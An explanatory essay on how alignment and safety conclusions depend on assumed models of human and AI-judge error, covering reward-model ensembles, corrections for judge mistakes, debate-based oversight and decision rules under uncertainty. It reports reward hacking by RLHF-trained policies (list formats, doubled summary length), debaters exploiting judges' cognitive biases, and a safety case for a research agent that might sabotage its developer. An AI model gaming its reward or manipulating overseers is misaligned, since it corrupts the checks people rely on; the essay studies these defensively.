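In the paper's example, Alice likes some objects on a road more than others, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers always turning right to always turning left. Six pieces of feedback narrow the answer to between −0.62 and 1.02. The method's estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be off by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could be off by up to 1.64. The true value was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't show which direction Alice prefers, and an analyst should report that along with the midpoint.

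The feasible set depends on the human judgement model. The method assumes that Alice's comparisons contain no mistakes and that her demonstrations fall short of the best possible behaviour by no more than a known amount. If one comparison is wrong, the set may exclude her true reward, and the error could then exceed 0.82.

An analyst can extend the method by finding the feasible rewards under each human judgement model in the plausible set and combining them. In the earlier table of eight models, the reward gap between A and B ranged from −0.15 to 1.10. Reporting the midpoint, about 0.48, could give an error of at most about 0.63, while reporting the Bradley-Terry estimate of 0.85 could give an error of 1.00. This calculation accounts for a directional bias because the analyst included a model with one in the plausible set.

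### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. Developers use ensembles mainly to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. If only one member makes a particular mistake, the others' scores may reveal it.

Suppose four members give a response a reward of 2 and the fifth gives it −1. A safer response gets 1 from all five. The developer can combine the scores in several ways:

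- Averaging gives the first response 1.4, so it beats the safer one.
- Taking the minimum gives it −1, so the safer response wins.
- Penalising disagreement subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, which is about 1.34 here. The safer response wins if the multiple is more than about 0.3.

Taking the minimum makes sense only if the members share a zero point, which the votes don't determine. One member might give two responses rewards of 12 and 11, while another gives the same responses 2 and 1. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero.

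In one study, researchers built ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and had either shared or separate pretraining. They used single reward models and ensembles to pick the best of many summaries, then used a separate, larger reward model to compare each pick with an ordinary summary. The larger model scored the pick higher 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Both ensembles averaged their models' scores. The rule for combining scores usually made little difference, though taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules.

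Ensembles also reduced reward hacking during RLHF but didn't eliminate it. About 8% of the responses in the chatbot's preference data used a list format, and preferred and rejected responses used it equally often. After training with an ensemble, the chatbot used a list format in about half of its responses. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble had learned from preferences between summaries. All five ensemble members rewarded these changes, so combining their scores didn't reveal the problem.

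Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline responses that resemble the training data. But training can push a policy towards unusual responses, where all the members may make the same mistake. The researchers also found more reward hacking with a separate AI judge than with the larger reward model, which was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble.

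### One formula for the usual rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual rules from a single formula. If r₁ to r_K are the rewards from K members, the combined reward is:

−λ × ln[(exp(−r₁/λ) + … + exp(−r_K/λ))/K]

The formula comes from imagining an opponent who can give more weight to the members with low scores but is penalized for moving away from equal weights. When λ is large, the penalty is large and the formula gives the average. When λ is close to 0, the opponent can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ.

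The table applies both versions to the rewards 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1.

| λ | Full formula | Mean − variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −7.60 |

The versions agree when λ is large, but at 0.1 the variance version gives a reward far below the lowest individual score. Hahami and colleagues warn about this problem but still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because a few members provide little information about the rest of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. Their recommendation seems risky if λ is also the KL coefficient, because at λ = 0.005 the variance version would give this response a reward of about −179. They allow a separate coefficient for the opponent, which would avoid this, but the developer would then have to choose its value.

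The paper also shows that a different derivation reverses the sign of the penalty. If the developer averages over the uncertainty in the reward without imagining an opponent, disagreement raises the combined reward. The penalty therefore reflects a decision to be cautious and doesn't follow from probability theory alone. The paper contains no experiments, so it clarifies what each rule assumes but doesn't show which works best.

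### An ensemble of human judgement models

The preference-trained members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles were all fitted to the same votes with the Bradley-Terry model. Their random seeds differed, so they started from different points and made different mistakes, but they shared the same assumption about how people judge. If raters favour long answers, training pushes every member to favour them too. More votes will make the members agree more closely without removing this bias, and a penalty for disagreement has no effect on an error that all the members share.

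An alternative is to train each ensemble member under a different model of human judgement. One might assume the Bradley-Terry model, another that 10% of labels are flipped, another that people favour longer answers, and another a linear link function. A long, padded answer would get a high score from most members and a lower one from the member that corrects for length. This disagreement would reflect uncertainty about how people judge as well as chance differences in training. For robots, some members could assume that people judge by partial return and others by regret.

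Neither Eisenstein and colleagues nor Hahami and colleagues test such an ensemble, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Mandal and colleagues mention a related method by Fisch and colleagues, which trains a policy to do well across a class of reward models, but they object that it is unclear how to choose the class. One way would be to base it on a plausible set of human judgement models.

The rule for combining the scores would still need care, because the choice of zero point can change which response wins. Suppose an ensemble has three members, which assume Bradley-Terry, 10% flips and a length bonus of 1.00. Their reward gaps between A and B are 0.85, 1.10 and −0.15. If each member's rewards for A, B and C average 0, the minimum is 0.56 for A and 0.38 for B, so A wins. If each member instead gives B a reward of 0, the gaps stay the same, but the minimum is −0.15 for A and 0 for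 B, so B wins. The developer should fix the zero point in advance, for example at the average reward of the starting policy's responses, and check whether another reasonable choice changes the result.

Averaging avoids this problem, because the average gap between A and B is 0.60 wherever the zero point is. But the average depends on how many members make each assumption. Adding two more members that ignore length would raise the average gap, even if they brought no new evidence. Repeated members don't affect the minimum, but a single far-fetched member can determine it. An ensemble also can't penalise a bias that none of its members corrects. Detecting such a bias requires outside information, such as expert labels or the bias detector that Horter and colleagues used to adjust β for each comparison.

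A fair test would start with simulated raters whose true preferences and biases are known. Researchers could train one ensemble whose members assume different models of human judgement, and another of the same size whose members differ only in their random seeds, using the same votes and network for both. They could then train a policy with each ensemble and compare the policies' true rewards. The test should include one bias that a member of the mixed ensemble corrects and one that no member corrects, because the mixed ensemble has a clear advantage only in the first case.

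## How do safety conclusions depend on the assumed errors of judges?

Before releasing a chatbot, a developer may want to show that its share of unsafe responses is below a fixed threshold. People can't read every response in a large test, so developers often have another AI model judge whether each one is safe. The judge makes mistakes, and the estimated share of unsafe responses depends on what the developer assumes about those mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that raw figures from such judges are generally biased, and that evaluators typically publish them without confidence intervals.

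### Correcting for missed cases and false alarms

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity, s, is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags. Specificity, t, is the share of safe responses that it passes. If θ is the true share of unsafe responses, the judge correctly flags sθ of all responses and wrongly flags (1 − t)(1 − θ) of them, so the flagged rate p is:

p = sθ + (1 − t)(1 − θ)

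Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Suppose at most 2% of a chatbot's responses may be unsafe, and the judge flags 300 of 10,000, or 3%. If the judge flags 90% of unsafe responses (s = 0.90) and passes 98% of safe ones (t = 0.98), the corrected share of unsafe responses is 0.01/0.88, or 1.1%, and the chatbot meets the limit. About 198 of the 300 flags are false alarms. If s = 0.50 and t = 0.99, the corrected share is 0.02/0.49, or 4.1%, and the chatbot fails. In that case, about 96 flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed about 204 unsafe responses. The table shows the corrected share for other values of s and t.

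| Sensitivity | t = 0.97 | t = 0.98 | t = 0.99 | t = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.90 | 0% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| s = 0.70 | 0% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| s = 0.50 | 0% | 2.1% | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| s = 0.20 | 0% | 5.6% | 10.5% | 15.0% |

Specificity matters far more than sensitivity here. With t = 0.98, the chatbot meets the limit as long as the judge catches at least 52% of unsafe responses, but with t = 0.99 it fails even if the judge catches them all. When s = 0.90, the chatbot fails if specificity is above about 98.8%, so a judge that raises fewer false alarms than the developer assumed could reverse the conclusion. Specificity also cannot be below 97%, because false alarms alone would then exceed the 3% flagged rate.

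### What the developer has to know about the judge

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, without outside evidence about the judge, the share of responses it flags is consistent with any true share of unsafe responses from 0 to 100%. For example, a judge that flags 3% of responses at random would flag 3% whether the responses were all safe or all unsafe. Assuming that the judge flags unsafe responses at least as often as safe ones doesn't narrow this range, because the judge could still flag both equally often.

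The range narrows if the developer can show that sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b:

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

With a = 0.90 and b = 0.98, the true share lies between 1.0% and 3.3%. The chatbot could still exceed the limit, even though the judge is at least as good as in the favourable case above, because the judge might raise no false alarms. Every flag would then be a real failure. To show that the chatbot meets the limit, the developer also needs evidence that enough of the flags are false alarms.

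A flagged rate of zero can be misleading too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of AI agents handling customers' transactions that recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure and, in one batch, flagged nothing. The paper argues that such a result can't put an upper bound on the true failure rate without independent human data, since the judge may have missed the failures in that batch. If human review had shown that the judge catches at least 20% of failures of the relevant kind, for example, then zero flags in 10,000 responses would put the failure rate below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence.

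Developers usually estimate s and t by having people label a sample of responses that the judge has also labelled. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. They first convert the limit on unsafe responses into a limit on flags:

limit on flags = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1) × limit on unsafe responses

If a judge flags 90% of unsafe responses (s = 0.90) and correctly passes 98% of safe ones (t = 0.98), a 2% limit on unsafe responses becomes a 3.76% limit on flagged responses. The limit on flags must then be lowered to keep the chance of approving a chatbot that exceeds the 2% limit to, say, 5%. If people have checked 500 safe responses and 10 unsafe ones, the limit on flags falls to 2.7%, so a chatbot with 3% of its responses flagged does not pass. If they have checked 2,000 safe responses and 20 unsafe ones, the limit is 3.1%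 and the chatbot passes. Most of the reduction comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate.

The judge isn't much use in this example. An ordinary test using only the human labels would approve the chatbot if fewer than about 1.5% of the 2,020 checked responses were unsafe, while the judge-based test requires a corrected share below about 1.3%. Feng and colleagues prove that a judge improves on human labels only if it is accurate enough, and a false alarm rate of 2% is high when the limit is also 2%.

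### Setting bounds on the judge's errors

When human labels are scarce, the estimates of s and t can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the values of θ, s and t that together make all the human and judge labels most probable, while keeping s and t within set bounds.

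The method uses the human labels to set bounds on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge caught 9 of 10 unsafe responses, the bounds are roughly 71% and 94%. If it caught 90 of 100, they narrow to about 86% and 93%. These are 75% credible intervals, so the true sensitivity has about a one in four chance of lying outside them. Shen and colleagues accept this because tighter bounds make the estimate less variable. But if the bounds are wrong, they introduce an error that more data won't remove, and with enough data the unconstrained method does better.

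On SafeRLHF, a dataset for studying unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by around 9% compared with leading alternatives. A version that sets separate bounds for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by over 30% when human labels were scarce. These gains in precision are useful, but they wouldn't settle a case like the one above, where plausible assumptions give 1.1% and 4.1%.

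Shen and colleagues also explain why the results in the earlier table depended mostly on specificity. Let θ be the share of responses that are unsafe. When the assumed error rates are slightly off, an error in the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) has (1 − θ)/θ times the effect of an equal error in sensitivity. If 2% of responses are unsafe, the ratio is 49. An analyst with a limited budget for human labels should therefore include plenty of safe responses in the labelled sample.

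### Judges that do worse on some tasks

All these methods become unreliable if the judge's error rates differ between the responses people checked and the ones under test. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy under adversarial testing depended heavily on which model they were assessing, and that many judges were close to random guessing. The choice of judge matters too. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automated judges on Chinese safety questions disguised in various ways, and no judge had both the highest sensitivity and the fewest false alarms.

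Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, calculate the resulting error. Suppose the developer measures s₀ and t₀ on one set of tasks, but the judge's real error rates for the system under test are s₁ and t₁. With unlimited data, the corrected estimate is wrong by:

[θ(s₁ − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t₁)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

A developer might measure the judges' sensitivity as 0.90 and specificity as 0.98 on short tasks, when the true values for a system doing long tasks are 0.50 and 0.99. If the true unsafe share is 4.1%, the developer would then report 1.1%. A larger test would make the developer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

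Large changes of this kind may be realistic. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. It measured the sensitivity of three judges, meaning the share of successful attempts each judge recognised. Sensitivity was 84–88% on the shortest third of attempts and 18–48% on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they caution that length may not be the cause of the difference.

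They then compared methods for estimating the success rates of four agents, using partly simulated data. Given the exact average error rates, the standard correction was still off by up to 24.5 percentage points. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Two agents swap places in the ranking when the difference between the errors in their estimates is larger than the difference between their true success rates.

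*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar reversal with real answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, but when the correction used the same judge error rates for both models, it put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was almost useless on Gemma 3's answers, where s + t − 1 was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Because the correction divides by s + t − 1, a small value magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates.

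Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to report s, t and s + t − 1 for each model, with their uncertainties, and to make weaker claims when these figures are poor.

### Random audits and uncovered tasks

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of the responses under test. A statistical model first predicts how likely each response is to be unsafe, based on the judge's verdict and the type of task. The human checks are then used to measure how wrong those predictions are. Suppose the predictions add up to 100 unsafe responses out of 10,000, and people check a random 1,000. If the predictions for those 1,000 add up to 10 but people find 41 unsafe responses, the predictions are 31 too low for a tenth of the data. Multiplying this shortfall by ten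 and adding it to the original 100 gives an estimate of 410 unsafe responses, or 4.1%.

This estimate is unbiased even if the prediction model is poor, as long as the checkers are right and the sample is random, with known chances of selection. In the test with four agents, the average error was below 0.3 percentage points for each.

The alternative, measuring the judge's errors separately for every type of task, takes far more labels. With 48 types, 600 labels adequately covered types that made up only 21% of the work under test, and the typical error was 19 percentage points. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 8 points. Randomly auditing 12% of the responses under test kept the typical error at about 2 points.

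If nobody can audit the system, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting an identified set, which is a range of possible rates. The developer corrects the estimate for the types of task with enough labels and allows any rate from 0 to 100% for the rest. In their example, successes on the covered tasks made up 44.5% of all attempts, and the uncovered tasks made up 20%, so the success rate was between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge was as accurate on uncovered tasks as on covered ones gave 43.1%, which is below the range. It would be hard to show with this approach that a chatbot meets a 2% safety limit, because the chatbot could exceed the limit on uncovered tasks alone if they made up more than 2% of the total.

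### Can several judges replace human labels?

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict may not help. If a judge is right 40% of the time on some kind of response, and its answers are independent, the majority of three answers is right only 35% of the time.

Several different judges can do better if they make their mistakes independently. Two such judges agree more often than chance only because both respond to the truth:

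P(both flag) − p₁p₂ = θ(1 − θ)(s₁ + t₁ − 1)(s₂ + t₂ − 1)

With two judges, a developer can measure three quantities (each judge's flag rate and how often the two agree), but there are five unknowns (the unsafe share and each judge's two error rates). With three judges, there are seven measurable quantities and seven unknowns. If each judge is better than chance, the developer can then calculate all seven unknowns without human labels.

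However, AI judges often have similar training and may make the same mistakes. The formula would wrongly count agreement caused by a shared mistake as evidence of accuracy. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that judges systematically prefer the outputs of related models and warns against treating a judge's agreement with such a model as independent confirmation.

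Ameur and colleagues set a bound, Γ, on how far the judges' pattern of agreement may depart from what independence implies. Each value of Γ gives a range of possible answers. In one simulation, the true success rate was 52.5%, and the estimate assuming independence was 50.2%. The range was 41.3% to 59.7% when Γ was large enough to cover the actual dependence, and 45.7% to 54.7% when Γ was half that value.

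The size of Γ has to come from human labels, separate experiments or a range that the analyst fixed in advance, because the verdicts of the same three judges can't show how large it should be. Without that justification, Ameur and colleagues advise reporting the estimate under independence, showing how it changes with Γ, and not certifying any ordering of the systems. Even with a justified Γ, one system ranks above another only if its whole range is above the other's. For example, if two agents have estimated success rates of 60% and 50%, their order holds as long as Γ adds less than 5 points on either side of each estimate. Readers can then decide whether the Γ that would reverse the order is believable.

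Knowing which judges agreed also helps. Chen and colleagues combined three AI models' labels of toxic comments with outside evidence about each model's accuracy. Tracking which model gave which label roughly halved the range of possible answers, compared with counting votes. Trusted labels can also help measure dependence between judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that its estimate of dependence was stable when those labels contained random errors, but cautions that systematic errors could still distort it.

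### Random flips and directional errors

A common way to test a safety ranking is to flip some of the judge's labels at random and see whether the ranking changes. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *XL-SafetyBench* for a benchmark that measures, among other things, how often chatbots give in to harmful requests in ten countries. Their main judge had agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 responses to such requests. They ran 1,000 simulations with flip rates based on the observed disagreements, and some higher rates. The rankings hardly changed, with average rank correlations of 0.933 to 0.975, where 1 means an identical order.

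Choi and colleagues say that this supports robustness to random errors but doesn't rule out systematic bias. Suppose chatbot A gives unsafe responses 30% of the time and chatbot B 40%. If 17% of labels flip at random, the apparent rates are 37% and 43%. The gap shrinks, but A still looks safer. Now suppose the judge makes no mistakes about A but misses a third of B's unsafe responses because B phrases them politely. B's apparent rate falls to 27%, so B looks safer, even though the judge has made fewer than half as many mistakes as in the random case.

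An analyst can test for this by changing labels in one direction only. Here, the ranking reverses when the judge misses more than 25% of B's unsafe responses. The analyst can then have people check a sample of B's responses that the judge passed, to see whether the judge misses that many.

Comparing several AI judges provides only weak evidence against a shared bias. In *XL-SafetyBench*, two alternative judges agreed with each other on harmful requests (0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) more than either agreed with people (0.59 and 0.69). Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would careless human labelling, and only one person per country labelled the responses.

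Random errors can change whether a system appears to meet a fixed limit, even when they leave a ranking intact. If 2% of labels flip at random, a chatbot with 1% unsafe responses appears to have about 3%.

### Removing a few votes

Conclusions can also be sensitive to small changes in the data, even when the model of human judgement stays the same. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both removed votes, the version that moved into first place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th.

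Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models, remove the most influential votes, and refit the ranking to confirm that it has changed. The method can miss fragile rankings, but any reversal it finds is real. Rankings on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert annotators, were more robust. Changing the top model there required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%.

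This check varies the data under the Bradley-Terry assumption, while sensitivity analysis over human judgement models varies the assumption itself on the same data. A conclusion can pass either check and fail the other. If 501 people prefer A and 499 prefer B, every model with only random errors ranks A first, but removing three votes for A reverses the order. If 700,000 people prefer A and 300,000 prefer B, removing a handful of votes doesn't change the order, but B may still be better if raters favour long answers and A is longer.

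The two kinds of fragility can also interact. Under Bradley-Terry, an upset has a large influence because the model gives it a very low probability. Suppose the stronger chatbot should win 95% of the time. If the analyst assumes that 5% of labels are flipped, a loss by that chatbot affects the estimated gap only about half as much, because the voter may have clicked the wrong button. The vote-removal check would therefore be worth repeating under each human judgement model in the plausible set.

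### When the human labels are biased

The corrections and audits above treat human labels as correct. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators can change which prompts count as harmful, and recent experiments suggest that careful checkers may also make systematic mistakes.

Debate is a proposed method of supervision in which two AI systems expose flaws in each other's cases before a judge. Safety arguments for it have to allow for some rate of error by the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used a style of argument designed to exploit a cognitive bias. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong.

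The study doesn't show how often such arguments would arise in practice. The researchers told the AI systems to use them, and kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge. The effects of individual styles were too uncertain to establish.

Giving people more chances to check answers may not solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people assessing an AI system's answers became more confident in them after doing research online, even when the answers were wrong. Neither of the simple checking procedures tested had an overall advantage, though the researchers stress that more elaborate ones might work.

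Errors that people share with the AI judge are especially hard to detect. In the earlier chatbot example, 4.1% of responses are unsafe, and the judge catches half of them and passes 99% of safe ones. If the human checkers miss exactly the same unsafe responses as the judge, the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 100%, and the corrected share of unsafe responses is 2.0%. A random audit by the same people would give the same estimate, since both methods estimate how many responses people would call unsafe.

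An analyst can also vary the assumptions about the checkers' errors. If the checkers miss a share m of unsafe responses but never call a safe one unsafe, the true share of unsafe responses is the corrected estimate divided by 1 − m. For the estimate of 1.1%, the chatbot exceeds the 2% limit if m is more than about 43%. The analyst could estimate m roughly by mixing in responses that experts already know to be unsafe, provided that these are as hard to recognise as the unsafe responses the chatbot produces.

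## When is the sensitivity too large to act on?

A developer who estimates that 1.1% to 4.1% of a chatbot's responses are unsafe still has to decide whether to release it. Anywhere in that range, the chatbot would pass a 5% limit and fail a 1% limit. However wide the range is, it becomes a problem only when the best action changes within it, and even then the wrong choice may be only slightly worse than the right one.

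In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) study robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. Most methods assume that people weight each outcome by its probability. They test an alternative, cumulative prospect theory, which allows for people who overweight rare bad events and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. In preliminary experiments with preferences from risk-sensitive users, learners that assumed prospect theory had substantially lower regret.

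Suppose a user is indifferent between waiting ten seconds and taking a 1% risk of a collision. If the user judges the risk correctly, a collision is as bad as waiting 1,000 seconds. If the user mistakes the 1% risk for 5%, a collision is only as bad as waiting 200 seconds. Now suppose a robot must choose between waiting five seconds and taking a 1% risk of a collision. The risk is as bad as waiting ten seconds under the first assumption and two seconds under the second, so the best action depends on which assumption is right. But waiting is at most three seconds worse than taking the risk, while taking the risk could be five seconds worse than waiting. The robot can therefore wait without anyone settling which assumption is right, even though the two differ fivefold on how bad a collision is.

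### Three rules that pick different policies

Other mistakes lose a lot of value. Suppose a developer has trained two policies, P1 and P2, and could also use a safe fallback, such as keeping the existing system. Two human judgement models, M1 and M2, fit the votes equally well. The table gives each option's value and regret under each model.

| Option | Value under M1 | Value under M2 | Regret under M1 | Regret under M2 | Largest regret |
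|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| P2 | 4 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Safe fallback | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Manski reports a consensus among decision theorists that an option can be discarded if another is at least as good under both models and better under one. The developer can't discard any option on that basis, because each beats each of the others under one of the models.

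The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. The worst values for P1, P2 and the fallback are −20, −2 and 0, so it picks the fallback. The minimax regret rule picks P2, the option whose largest regret is smallest. The expected value rule requires a probability p that M1 is true. P1 is worth 30p − 20 on average, and P2 is worth 6p − 2, so the rule picks P1 if p is above 3/4, the fallback if p is below 1/3, and P2 in between.

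Maximin makes most sense when a mistake would be severe and irreversible. It needs no probabilities, but it ignores everything except the worst case, so it would reject a policy worth 1,000 under M1 and −0.01 under M2. The statistician Leonard Savage criticised this pessimism in 1951, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. He proposed minimax regret instead. Maximin can also fail to choose at all. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) notes that if every option could turn out arbitrarily badly, maximin typically accepts any decision.

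So the rule depends on the fallback being safe. If the fallback is an existing chatbot, it may have learned from the same raters as P1 and P2, in which case a bias in those raters' votes affects it too. The analyst should score the fallback under every human judgement model rather than set its value to 0.

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) calls minimax regret a reasonable choice when it is hard to assign probabilities. But minimax regret treats a missed benefit of 6 as being as bad as a harm of 6. A developer who has promised not to leave users worse off can't accept P2, which leaves them worse off under M2.

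The rule's choice also depends on options that nobody would use. Suppose an engineer proposes P3, worth −30 under M1 and 10 under M2. The best value under M2 is now 10, so the largest regrets become 30 for P1, 12 for P2, 10 for the fallback and 40 for P3. Adding P3 changes the rule's choice from P2 to the fallback, even though P3 itself ranks last.

Mixing options can sometimes reduce the largest regret. Manski has studied planners who can give different treatments to different people. If one user in six gets P1 and the rest get P2, the average value is 5 under M1 and −5 under M2, and the largest regret falls from 6 to 5. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also finds that minimax regret mixes two options when the evidence doesn't show which is better. Mixing makes sense if each user's loss affects only that user, but it is much less attractive if a single failure of P1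 could harm everyone.

Expected value is the only one of the three rules that can use evidence that one model is more likely than the other. The votes don't provide that evidence here, because both models fit them equally well. A developer who gives M1 a probability of 80% picks P1, and one who gives it 70% picks P2. By the first developer's estimate, P1 is better by only 1.2 on average, but it is worse by 18 if M2 is true. I would not want a safety decision to depend on the difference between 70% and 80% when there is little evidence for either number.

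### The units also matter

The rationality parameter β doesn't affect the ranking of policies under a single human judgement model, but it can affect a decision that compares values across models. Suppose β, which represents how reliable raters are, were four times as large in M2. Reward gaps under M2 would shrink to a quarter of their size, making P1 worth −5 and P2 worth −0.5. P1's largest regret would then be 5, the smallest of the three, so minimax regret would pick P1. Expected value would pick P1 if M1 were more than 43% likely, rather than more than 75%.

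Only maximin gives the same answer after rescaling, because the fallback stays at 0 and the other two values stay negative. The analyst should therefore state values in a unit that means the same under every model, such as money or the number of accidents.

### What if the range is itself a guess?

All three rules take the list of models as given. But nobody can check the list against people's true preferences, so the analyst has to guess which models belong on it. If the analyst hadn't thought of M2, P1 would have won under every rule. Manski says that decision theory doesn't cover possibilities nobody has thought of.

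Tipping points are a partial answer. If P2 is worth −2 under M2, minimax regret prefers P1 as long as P1's loss under M2 is below 6. To use this threshold, a reader only needs to judge whether the loss is likely to be above or below 6. Tipping points don't help with a bias missing from the list.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute face the same difficulty in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers train the agent through debates, and a model that simulates human judges decides who wins. Random errors by the judges should average out over training, so the safety case has to limit systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues list how low the error rate must be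 as an unsolved problem.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that we don't know which ones. ε is a share of questions, not a rate of random flips. Irving proposes a debate in which Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may overrule any human answers he likes, as long as they make up no more than ε of all questions. If there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule ten answers. Alice loses if her case depends on any one of those ten, but wins if eleven separate answers would each be enough to prove it.

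This builds a sensitivity analysis into the debate, since Bob searches for the errors that would reverse the conclusion. The guarantee assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it depends on which questions count towards ε. People might be wrong on only 1% of everyday questions, but skilled debaters could steer towards that 1%, and then people could be wrong every time. Irving raises this problem himself. Developers can find out which questions trained debaters ask, but they still won't know from that how often people answer them correctly.

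In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε or test it by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Wei Dai also worried that the method might be too strict. The answers relevant to one question may be a tiny fraction of all answers, so Bob could overrule every one of them and win even when Alice is right.

The first of Irving's two replies about setting ε was to get more accurate answers to some questions by putting more effort into them, for example with larger teams, more expertise and more time. Suppose ordinary judges disagree with such a team on 3% of questions, and the team is wrong on at most 1%. The ordinary judges are then wrong on between 2% and 4%. This estimate is useful, but the 1% is another assumption, and extra effort doesn't guarantee better answers. Recchia and colleagues found that people who did more research could become more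 confident in wrong answers. The sample must also come from the right mix of questions, which Irving concedes is hard to know.

His second reply was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving said this option "isn't amazing" but expected developers to set many safety parameters this way. It is a sensible way to choose a level of protection, but it provides no evidence about how often people are wrong. If the system can't make progress with ε above 2% and people are wrong on 5% of questions, the guarantee fails. A developer who sets ε this way should report that the argument holds if people are wrong on at most 2% of the relevant questions, and leave readers to judge whether that condition is met.

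Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected that human errors have more structure than a single number can express. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or flattered, and some of these mistakes are predictable. The ε assumption partly allows for this, because Bob can choose the most damaging pattern of errors. But an ε measured on rested people may be too low for judges facing an AI that has learned to manipulate them.

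### Choosing the range to suit the conclusion

An analyst who has to guess the range of models can also abuse it. They can add an extreme model and apply maximin if they want to block a policy, or leave out the model that makes it look bad if they want to release it. Manski calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy".

The usual reply is to fix the plausible set before seeing the results. The developer should fix the decision rule and the units then too, because changing either can reverse the choice in the example above. Even then, someone who can guess the results may choose a convenient range in advance. Letting people who disagree with the developer add models to the set, as long as they give reasons, would help. A developer who profits from a release and doesn't bear all the harm from a failure also shouldn't choose the decision rule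 alone. Manski would have society choose what counts as welfare and researchers list the possibilities.

A wide range can be a correct result. Manski recounts that in 1954 three statisticians suggested calculating the largest error that missing answers could cause in a survey. One of them, William Cochran, later played down the idea because the numbers were too large to be useful. But the numbers were large because the survey could establish little without further assumptions, and ignoring them wouldn't have made the survey more informative.

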